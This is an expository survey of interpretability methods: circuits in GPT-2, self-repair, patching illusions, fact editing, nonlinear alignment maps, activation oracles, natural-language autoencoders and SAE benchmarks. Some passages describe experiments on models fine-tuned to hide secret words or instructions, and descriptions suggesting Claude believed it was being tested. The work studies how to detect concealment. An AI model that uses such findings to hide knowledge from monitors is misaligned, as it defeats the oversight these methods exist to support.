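Laubrock located a change in behaviour by copying activations between models and seeing where the copy made a difference. To conclude that a model does its work at such places, a researcher has to assume locality, which can mean three things:

- Concentration: a few components do most of the work.
- Independence: changing one component doesn't change what the others do.
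- Single-layer reading: a researcher can interpret one layer without looking at the rest.

Explaining a behaviour with a circuit assumes that a few components compute it, since a list of thousands of heads and neurons wouldn't explain much. Ranking components by the effect of removing each one assumes that they work independently, because otherwise each score also includes how other components respond to the removal. Concluding from a failed probe that the model lacks a property, or treating one layer's SAE latents as a full list of the model's features, assumes that each feature can be read from a single layer. A probe that finds a property at layer 20 doesn't need that assumption. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that some representations span several layers, and that attention heads, like neurons, can respond to unrelated things.

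### How GPT-2 picks a name

The best-known example of a circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

To find the heads responsible, they replaced one head's output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. They let this change reach the model's output directly, but not through other heads, and measured how much the preference for "Mary" fell. They then looked for earlier heads that influenced the ones they had found, and so on back through the network. The main steps of the circuit are:

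1. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice and pass on where it first appeared.
2. S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) use this to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. When Wang and colleagues fixed all the other heads at their average activations, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name.

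The circuit also suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra mention of "John" gave an error rate of 0.4%. The prediction succeeded, though somebody could have thought of this trick without the circuit.

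This is good evidence that the behaviour is concentrated in a subset of the attention heads, but the circuit also includes all the model's MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left running. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task.

### When removing a part changes nothing

A simple case shows how every part can look unimportant when the parts together are essential. Suppose two components each produce 1 when a behaviour should occur, and the output is the larger of the two:

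output = max(a, b)

Suppose a network has two copies of a component, and either one is enough to produce an output of 1. A researcher who removes one at a time sees no change, so both get a score of 0. Removing both lowers the output to 0. If the researcher starts with both removed and restores one, the output rises from 0 to 1, and that component gets a score of 1. The two procedures give opposite results for the same component, and the researcher can't tell from either one that there are two copies without also testing them together.

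Similarly, when Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads at once, the preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads started doing the same job. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

To check whether the circuit was missing anything else, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the results. If the model has two redundant copies of a component and the circuit includes only one, the circuit fails this test, because removing that copy stops the circuit but not the model. The circuit they had found did well when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups with the same function. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets that produced a gap as large as 87% of the model's original preference for the right name. A simpler circuit, with neither the backup heads nor the heads that work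 against the right name, came closer to the full model's performance. A good match in performance is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it.

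Researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's highest-scoring answer. The total effect is how much that score falls when the researchers replace the layer's output and run the later layers on the result. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since replacing the output also removes an input that later layers may depend on.

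Disabling an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Some late MLPs that normally lower the score of the preferred answer also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several model families when they disabled single heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score, but disabling it lowers that score by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the score ended up higher than it was before the head was disabled. A researcher therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every measured effect by a constant.

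Part of self-repair doesn't require any later component to respond. Before the model computes its token scores, layer normalisation divides the activation by its length. Suppose two heads each add 3 along the direction of the right answer, and everything else adds 8 at right angles to it. The activation is (6, 8), with length 10, so the answer's coordinate after rescaling is 0.6. Removing one head leaves (3, 8), with length 8.54, so the coordinate becomes 0.35. It falls by 0.25, less than the 0.3 the head had contributed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling could account for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

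### Repair or counterweight?

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of it has one. On their account, later components always oppose an earlier component, and disabling the earlier component removes what they were opposing.

Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the right answer's score, and a later neuron always subtracts 60% of what the first one adds. Together they contribute 5 − 3 = 2. Disabling the first neuron removes both effects, so the score falls by 2 instead of 5. The later neuron followed the same rule throughout, although the smaller drop makes it look as if the network repaired 3 points of damage.

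Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, they identified one or two core neurons that carried much of the judgement. Rather than just switching these neurons off, they varied their activation gradually. They describe the setting by a number λ, which is 1 for the neuron's normal activation and −1 for its activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value. At 0, the activation is halfway between. If later components follow a fixed rule, their contributions to the right answer should lie on a straight line:

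contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when λ is 0, and γ is how strongly the component depends on the core neurons. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. A component that acts only as an emergency backup would instead contribute a constant amount until λ fell below some level, and then contribute more.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted the contributions at two settings in between fairly well. This is evidence against a sudden switch, but many smooth curves would fit almost as well as a line. The researchers chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical. In the name task, seven of the ten GPT-2 heads they could test fitted the law, and all seven were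 counterweights.

They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The methods differ, and removing an activation often shortens the vector, while replacing it with its opposite may not.

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, independence fails in a fairly harmless way, because later components respond to the disabling of an earlier one by a rule that researchers can measure beforehand. The paper also gives striking evidence for concentration. Giving the one or two core neurons their opposite activations removed 53–57% of each model's preference for the right verdict. But nearly half remained, and the experiment covered only one task, using statements the model already judged correctly. Other tasks can involve many more neurons. Arora and colleagues needed roughly 200 to account for a choice of verb.

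### A patch through a dormant route

Whole heads and MLPs are coarse units, so researchers often patch a single direction within one. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a common method, trains the direction so that swapping an activation's component along it changes the model's answer as intended. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a swap can work even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

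They illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x through three hidden numbers:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The network's answer comes from h₃. The number h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is zero for every input. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in the activation from an input of 5, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The patch used the variation in h₁ to make h₂ nonzero, so it changed the output through a route the network never uses by itself.

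MLPs have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, an MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the neuron space has no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in an MLP of the name task and another in the residual stream at about the same point. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, with values above 100% meaning that the preference reversed on average:

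| What they patched | Direction in the MLP | Direction in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. In the MLP, the trained direction had a substantial effect, but patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the original answer. Even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, there was a direction with a larger effect, so a successful patch doesn't require the MLP to have learned anything about names.

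### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They applied the test in the table's middle row to h₃ in the tiny network, which Makelov and colleagues consider the true route. Part of the h₃ direction also lies in the space that has no effect on the output. Without that part, the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ fails the test too. Wu and colleagues conclude that the supposed illusions are ordinary facts about representations spread over many neurons.

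The objection shows that removing the disconnected part isn't a reliable test by itself, but it doesn't explain why patching the whole MLP had almost no effect. The MLP may carry two signals about the names that normally cancel, and the trained direction may isolate one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the same cancellation would have to happen in nearly every MLP between two components that communicate. Even if the signals did cancel, together they would contribute nothing to the model's usual answer.

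The two groups also disagree about how to measure success. The MLP patch reduced the preference for the right name by 47% but flipped the answer only 4% of the time. Wu and colleagues regard this result as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, and that three contributions of this size would be enough to flip the answer.

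The choice of measure also affects how local a behaviour looks. Wu and colleagues trained directions on single heads in the layer where information about the names' positions emerges. No head could flip the answer alone, and the two most important heads together flipped it less than 20% of the time, so they concluded that the information is spread across many heads. But a head that supplied a third of the necessary change would also never flip the answer alone. Their result shows that no single head is sufficient, but a few heads could still supply much of the change.

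### Directions that beat the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare the effect of patching each learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation. If a researcher splits an activation into perpendicular parts and patches each one separately, the effects add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. If patching the whole activation moves the answer by 1 and patching one direction moves it by 3, the remaining parts must move it by −2. The direction appears to have a larger effect than the whole activation because patching it alone leaves out the parts that move the answer the other way.

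Distributed alignment search (DAS) had a significantly larger effect than whole-activation patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested in six small models, where a place is one part of the sentence at one layer. In a movie-review task, for example, patching the whole activation at a verb produced 9% of the change that replacing the entire input would produce, while patching only the direction DAS found produced 86%.

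At 4,300 places, patching the whole activation had no detectable effect in the intended direction, even when it was patched together with another part of the sentence, but patching only the subspace that DAS found did have an effect. Makelov and colleagues described this pattern. The problem is common, but most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the full change.

Most of the excess comes from the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation, the directions roughly matched it. Since a direction's effect depends on the target the researcher sets, the size of that effect can't be used to measure how much the model relies on that place.

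Benchmarks can reward the same excess. CausalGym uses 29 tasks to rank methods for locating concepts by how strongly their interventions change the model's answer. The median score of DAS was two to three times that of patching the whole activation at every published model size. CausalGym also reports how far each method's score exceeds its score on a control task with arbitrary labels. By that measure, DAS beat whole-activation patching on the typical task only in the two smallest models.

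Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the released code mixes up token positions on 19 of the tasks. Correcting this brought some simpler methods, including linear probes, close to the whole-activation score, while DAS still scored above it.

Two other benchmarks, RAVEL and MIB, mostly score methods by how often an intervention produces the intended answer. If patching the whole activation already succeeds every time, a direction with an inflated effect gets the same perfect score. A high rank on these benchmarks is good evidence that a method can control the answer, but weaker evidence that it has found where the model computes that answer.

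### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

The same problem arises when researchers edit facts. ROME, a method from Meng and colleagues (2022), can make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome by changing the output matrix W of one MLP:

new W = W + abᵀ

For any activation x inside the MLP, this edit adds (b · x)a to the output. The vector b responds to the Eiffel Tower, and a pushes the model towards "Rome".

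Meng and colleagues used patching to find where the model stores a fact, then edited the fact there with a method called ROME. If the fact were stored in one place, edits should work best there. But Hase and colleagues (2023) found that ROME also works in layers where patching suggests the fact isn't stored.

Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. They showed that a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention along one direction of the MLP's activations. When they removed the part of that direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the intervention lost almost all its effect. An edit can therefore make the model output "Rome" by creating a new pathway through an MLP that wasn't involved in recalling "Paris".

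Their separate patching experiment on facts is less convincing, because they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may have learned only to return one particular answer. The comparison with ROME doesn't depend on that experiment.

A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where a fact was stored. Makelov and colleagues also cite findings that editing one fact often fails to update others that follow from it. A team that tries to remove dangerous knowledge by editing one layer would have to check whether the model can still retrieve it another way.

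### What attribution graphs hold fixed

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, trace a computation through many small units instead of whole attention heads or MLPs. To build one, researchers replace the model's MLPs with transcoders and run a single prompt. The nodes of the graph are the transcoder latents active on that prompt, and each connection shows how much one latent contributes to another.

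An ordinary transcoder covers one layer, so a feature the model builds up over several layers may appear as a chain of similar latents. A latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. This relaxes the assumption that each layer can be interpreted separately, though the condition that activates a latent must still be readable at a single layer. The method also keeps the assumption that a sparse set of latents describes the computation. Whatever the transcoders fail to reconstruct goes into error nodes, which can influence the answer but have no label.

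The method fixes the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at their values for that prompt so that the contributions add up. The graph can then show what information moved between tokens, but not why the heads attended to those tokens. In the name task, the graph could show the name movers copying "Mary", but it would leave out a crucial step, in which the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend.

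Fixing attention may matter less for other behaviours. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held attention patterns fixed, whole-activation patches kept 90% of their combined effect. Fixing the patterns also removed 58% of the excess effect of DAS, which means that much of the excess came from changing where the model attends. They tested short sentences with a single-token answer, and attention could play a larger part in longer tasks.

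### Building locality into a model

Researchers can train a model so that small circuits are more likely, instead of looking for one in an ordinary model. Barez and colleagues include weight-sparse training among the methods for making models interpretable by design. Weight-sparse training keeps most of the network's weights at zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. For example, two layers of 1,000 neurons can have a million connections between them, but only 10,000 if each neuron in the second layer keeps ten inputs.

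Sparse weights make individual connections much easier to trace, but they don't guarantee that a behaviour uses few neurons. If each neuron has ten inputs, one neuron can depend on up to 1,000 others three layers back. A model with sparse weights could also learn two redundant copies of the same small circuit.

Requiring sparsity rules out most of the solutions that ordinary training could find, so a sparse model may need to be larger, or train for longer, to match the performance of a dense one. The two models could also solve the same task differently, so a team that finds a circuit in a sparse model would still have to test for it in the dense model it plans to deploy.

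## Could a tool do without assumptions about the model?

A researcher who doubts a tool's assumptions can switch to a tool that makes fewer. They could train a nonlinear probe instead of a linear one, or use a nonlinear alignment map instead of a rotation. But causal abstraction fails if the map can be any function, because every network that does a task then seems to implement every algorithm for it.

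### An alignment map without limits

An alignment map φ converts an activation h into new coordinates, φ(h). In those coordinates, the researcher swaps a variable's value between runs, then applies the inverse, φ⁻¹, to turn the result back into an activation.

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't say what kind of function φ must be. A φ that leaves the coordinates alone assumes that each variable has its own neurons, while a rotation assumes that variables lie along directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any invertible function. They proved that a map with perfect interchange intervention accuracy exists for every algorithm that solves the task, under five conditions:

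- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has activations that lead to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network does the task correctly.

In the addition example, suppose the algorithm first computes a + b and then adds c. Because every input has its own activation, φ can work like a lookup table, translating the activation for 1 + 2 + 3 into (3, "1 + 2 + 3") and the activation for 4 + 5 + 6 into (9, "4 + 5 + 6"). Copying the 9 into the first pair gives (9, "1 + 2 + 3").

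No input produces this pair, since 1 + 2 isn't 9, so the researcher can choose which activation φ⁻¹ maps it to. Any unused activation that makes the network answer 12 works, such as a point very close to the activation for 5 + 5 + 2. The swap then succeeds whether or not the network computes a + b. With a different table, the algorithm that starts with b + c would succeed too.

The conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers with random weights almost surely give different inputs different activations, if one ignores rounding. The condition about outputs can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every token.

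### Aligning an algorithm with a random network

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training would find it. To test whether training could find one, Sutter and colleagues used invertible neural networks as alignment maps.

Their first task gives a small network two pairs of vectors, x₁ and x₂, and x₃ and x₄. The network should answer "yes" if both pairs are equal (x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄) or if neither is. One candidate algorithm computes the two equalities and then compares them. When the maps were rotations, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which looks like evidence about where the network stores the equalities. When the maps were nonlinear, it no longer fell there. The most flexible map also reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

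The second task was the name task from the GPT-2 circuit, tested on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the second part of the sentence repeats the first name or the second. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. The 31- and 70-million-parameter models never learn the task, but nonlinear maps still aligned the algorithm with them after training, though less accurately than before. These results go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that do the task.

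Simpler maps began to work as the largest model trained. The model began to do the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers was nearly perfect from the start, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. A linear map was close to perfect only at the end, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own. This suggests that the network was by then computing more of the answer and the map less. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself, so even a linear map may supply part of the answer.

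For one algorithm, which stores x₁ and computes everything else in one step, accuracy stayed around 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small to align the algorithm with the model.

### The dilemma, and a test on new inputs

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps can miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, as in the "onion" representations of recurrent networks, while unrestricted maps find whatever algorithm the researcher proposes. No principle determines how much flexibility to allow in between. Researchers had already met this difficulty with probes, because a powerful probe can memorise labels. They responded with control tasks and with measures that weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity, but never settled how powerful a probe should be.

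It's unclear how much linear maps miss in practice. Geiger, Harding and Icard say in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that they know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, although some variables need several dimensions. But most of the studies they review looked only for linear structure and so would probably have missed a nonlinear variable.

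Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an old dispute in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if "implementing a computation" requires only some mapping from physical states to computational ones, the idea becomes trivial. Geiger and colleagues accept much of this. They think a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, if any map makes the interventions match, because the map then gives a researcher full control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such claim explains much, because a good explanation should predict what the network will do in untested situations.

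One example is a child who can tell whether two shapes are related in the same way as two faces. If the child works out each relation and then compares them, they should also manage shapes and arrows, provided they can tell up from down. If the child instead uses a lookup table for shapes and faces, we can't infer whether they would manage arrows. On this view, the right class of maps depends on the system and on what the researcher wants to predict. Linear maps are a reasonable choice where later parts of the system can easily read linear information.

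The nonlinear maps worked well on new sentences with familiar names, but when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names not used in training, accuracy was low. A test on new inputs can therefore expose such maps, but only if the inputs differ from the training data in a way that the proposed algorithm should ignore.

### Linear maps can invent features too

Restricting the map to linear functions rules out lookup tables. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can still connect two unrelated directions and make them look like one feature. They tested a rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones.

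Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (gender, number), and the model uses a plural verb if the second is above zero. "The man" gives (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1), so both take a singular verb. Now use the linear map

u = gender, w = number − gender

which turns the man into (−1, 0) and the woman into (1, −2). Copying the woman's u into the man's run gives (1, 0). To translate this back, we add u and w to get the number coordinate, which is now 1. The model switches to a plural verb, as if gender controlled number, although it never uses gender to choose a verb.

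In Pythia 1B, a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation was enough to find such a feature. The map rotates the activation and then applies an adjustable linear function to just two coordinates. This feature does no harm, because nobody would believe in it. The second case is more worrying, because a published benchmark had proposed the feature as a plausible part of how models add. In 27 + 64 = 91, the ones digits add up to more than 9, so the tens digit goes up by one. If a model stores this "carry" as a variable, replacing it with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer to 81.

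Rotations had failed to find a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map found one. The researchers removed the two dimensions involved to test whether the model uses this variable. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't use the variable, but not proof, because other components might have compensated for the loss.

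They also moved activations around within the two dimensions and recorded how the answers changed. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. The two directions could line up for real subject-verb agreement. A researcher could run this check on any variable they appear to have found with a map.

Another option is to restrict linear maps further. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, defines representations using only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. A limit like this might exclude some parasite features, because connecting two directions can require amplifying a small difference along one of them.

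### Several explanations for one small network

Even in a tiny network, many explanations can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then looked for logic gates that matched each neuron's activations and found an average of 535.8 complete interpretations per circuit. One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If "on" means above 0.3, the neuron is an OR gate, but if it means above 0.7, the neuron is an AND gate.

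They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Between them, they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, perhaps because it left less unused capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

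These counts exaggerate how much the explanations differ, since two circuits count as different even if they differ by one connection. But the two XOR algorithms do have different intermediate steps, and choosing the sparsest circuit didn't narrow the explanations to one. Nobody has counted the alternatives in a large language model, where trying every circuit is impossible.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not always be necessary. A team that only wants to change a behaviour can use any explanation that correctly predicts the effect of its interventions. A team that wants to remove the behaviour permanently has more reason to worry about whether its explanation is unique, because another circuit might start producing the behaviour.

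### Claims that the evidence can settle

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the evidence and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) proposes that interpretability researchers state their claims in these terms. They would specify the quantity they want to know (the estimand), the interventions needed to estimate it, and the explanations that fit the evidence equally well (the equivalence class). For the XOR network, both algorithms would be in the same equivalence class, so the researcher could claim only that the network behaves like every algorithm in that class under the tested interventions.

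Claims about refusal can differ in strength. Predicting refusal from activations supports a weaker claim than changing refusal by intervening on those activations, and neither establishes that a researcher has found "the refusal mechanism". It is harder still to say what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it answered, because this requires assumptions about what else stays the same.

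More varied data can make an equivalence class smaller. Joshi and colleagues describe an autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. If its assumptions hold, it recovers the concepts that vary, but not their order or scale. It can't separate sentiment from topic, though, if the two always change together in the pairs. A team needs individual features to edit a single fact, but may need only the right subspace for steering.

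In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The figure is rough because it depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes". The proposal makes assumptions easier to check, though it doesn't remove the need for them. For example, a team that assumes sentiment varies separately from topic can check whether it does in their data.

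### Asking a language model to read activations

Researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in words. These explainers don't require that concepts be directions or that only a few concepts be active at once, because a large network can learn to decode many kinds of structure.

An activation oracle answers questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles by fine-tuning copies of four language models. The oracle receives a question along with a placeholder token, and after an early layer the researchers add the activation they want to read, v, to the placeholder's own activation, h:

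h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

About a million training examples taught the oracles to answer questions about a model's instructions, to classify texts and to predict nearby words.

The researchers then tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to hide something. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On hidden instructions, the scores were 59% and 52%. On two of three such tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best methods that only prompt the model.

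An oracle could succeed by recovering the input text from the activation and then working out the answer itself. If it recovers "27 + 64", it can answer 91 even if the model it is reading hasn't computed the sum yet. A flexible alignment map has a similar problem, because it can perform computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 invented people and gave the oracle activations from prompts that contained only a name. The oracles answered about 14% of questions correctly for the open models and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, compared with about 5% for untrained copies of the open models. Since the facts weren't in the prompts, the oracles must have read some of them from the activations. But the open models correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people, so the oracles missed most of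 the facts the models had learned.

A team that relies on an oracle assumes that the skills the oracle learned from ordinary text carry over to hidden knowledge. When they don't, the oracle usually answers anyway, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that it doesn't express uncertainty reliably. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that extra training on activations from a model with a secret word can give an oracle blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

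The equation above contains another assumption. Dividing v by its length means the oracle never receives any information that the model stores in the length of the whole activation.

### Descriptions that identify an activation

Oracles need training questions with known answers. Natural-language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, instead learn by translating an activation into English and back. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, writes a short description z of the activation h. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild h from the description alone. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises as the average of

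1 − cos(AR(z), h)

where AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. This formula also ignores the activation's length.

For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations explained about 60–80% of the variance. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that the method explains only slightly less variance on lightly fine-tuned versions of a model.

But a description can be false and still allow a good reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. A library's shelf number identifies a book in the same way, without describing its contents. The training objective doesn't require readable English. The verbaliser writes it because its training starts with summaries that Claude wrote of the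 preceding text, and a penalty then keeps it close to that style. Anyone who reads the output as an account of the model's thinking assumes that text which identifies an activation also describes its role.

A description can identify an activation just by quoting the original text, because the reconstructor is built from the early layers of the same model and can largely recompute the activation from that text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version whose verbaliser reads activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of text, with no description, explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the full system. A verbaliser could therefore get most of the score just by copying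 text, although the quoting didn't clearly hurt the system on the other evaluations.

Researchers can test a description more directly by changing it. In one experiment that Šekrst and Geld discuss, Claude was writing a rhyming couplet and, according to the description, planned to end the line on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference. The model then ended the line on "mouse" about half the time. This is good evidence that the description captured something about the planned rhyme, because the edit might have had no effect on the output.

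Such tests are harder to interpret when a description attributes a belief to the model. When researchers made the prompts more realistic, fewer descriptions indicated that Claude believed it was being tested. Šekrst and Geld point out that a representation of how artificial a prompt looks would produce the same result. A team could separate the two explanations by using realistic prompts that announce a test and artificial-looking prompts from real users.

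## Do the usual scores reveal that an assumption is false?

Researchers rarely test an SAE's assumptions one by one. They train the SAE, compute a few standard scores, and treat high scores as a sign that it has found the model's features. That is reasonable only if an SAE that relies on a false assumption would score badly.

### Four scores and what they would show

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers have to judge SAEs indirectly. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, put eight kinds of evaluation into one benchmark. Four scores are especially common:

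- Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. If activations are sums of a few feature directions, and only the right directions can rebuild them from so few latents, a high value shows that the SAE has found those directions.
- Automated interpretability measures how well a language model can describe a latent. The model reads texts that activate the latent, writes a description, and uses it to predict which other texts will activate the latent. If each latent matches one feature, accurate predictions show that people could understand the features.
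- Sparse probing measures how well a few latents identify a known concept. Researchers choose the k latents that differ most between texts with and without the concept, then train a probe on those alone. If the model has a feature for the concept, high accuracy with k = 1 shows that one latent has captured it.
- Causal editing, in a test called RAVEL, measures whether latents can change one fact without changing others. Researchers copy selected latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", hoping that the model will place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others. If the model stores the two facts separately, a high value shows that the SAE has separated them too.

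Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE could have ideal scores for both sparsity and reconstruction and still explain nothing. If it had unlimited latents, it could use a separate one for each activation, so that only one latent was active at a time and every reconstruction was perfect.

### Tests with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, chose 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as features and built each activation as a weighted sum of about 20 of them. Linearity, superposition and sparsity were therefore true by construction. The SAEs also had the right number of latents, 3,200, and the right L0, 20.

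When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a dictionary vector with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features, and the other designs recovered 7–9%, mostly the frequent ones.

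Crowding alone doesn't explain the failures, because TopK succeeded with equal frequencies despite substantial interference. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 19 other active features add interference of roughly 0.45 to a reading of about 1.

TopK's prior, which treats every set of k latents as equally probable, helps explain its success. Independent, equally common features fit it closely, since the number active usually stays within five or so of 20 and no set of a given size is likelier than another. Korznikov and colleagues add that the hard limit leaves training less room to find a different decomposition. Uneven frequencies barely change how many features are active, but they make some sets far more probable than others, and TopK's recovery falls by more than half. (Part of the fall may have a simpler cause. The rarest features were active about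 three times in a million inputs, which leaves little to learn from.)

TopK did well here because its bias matched how the researchers had made the data, as SpaDE's did on round clusters. The result doesn't give us reason to expect TopK to work on activations made differently, such as those with concepts of unequal dimension. Explained variance also didn't reveal when the bias no longer matched the data. With uneven frequencies, it was the same for a design that recovered 43% of the features as for designs that recovered 7–9%.

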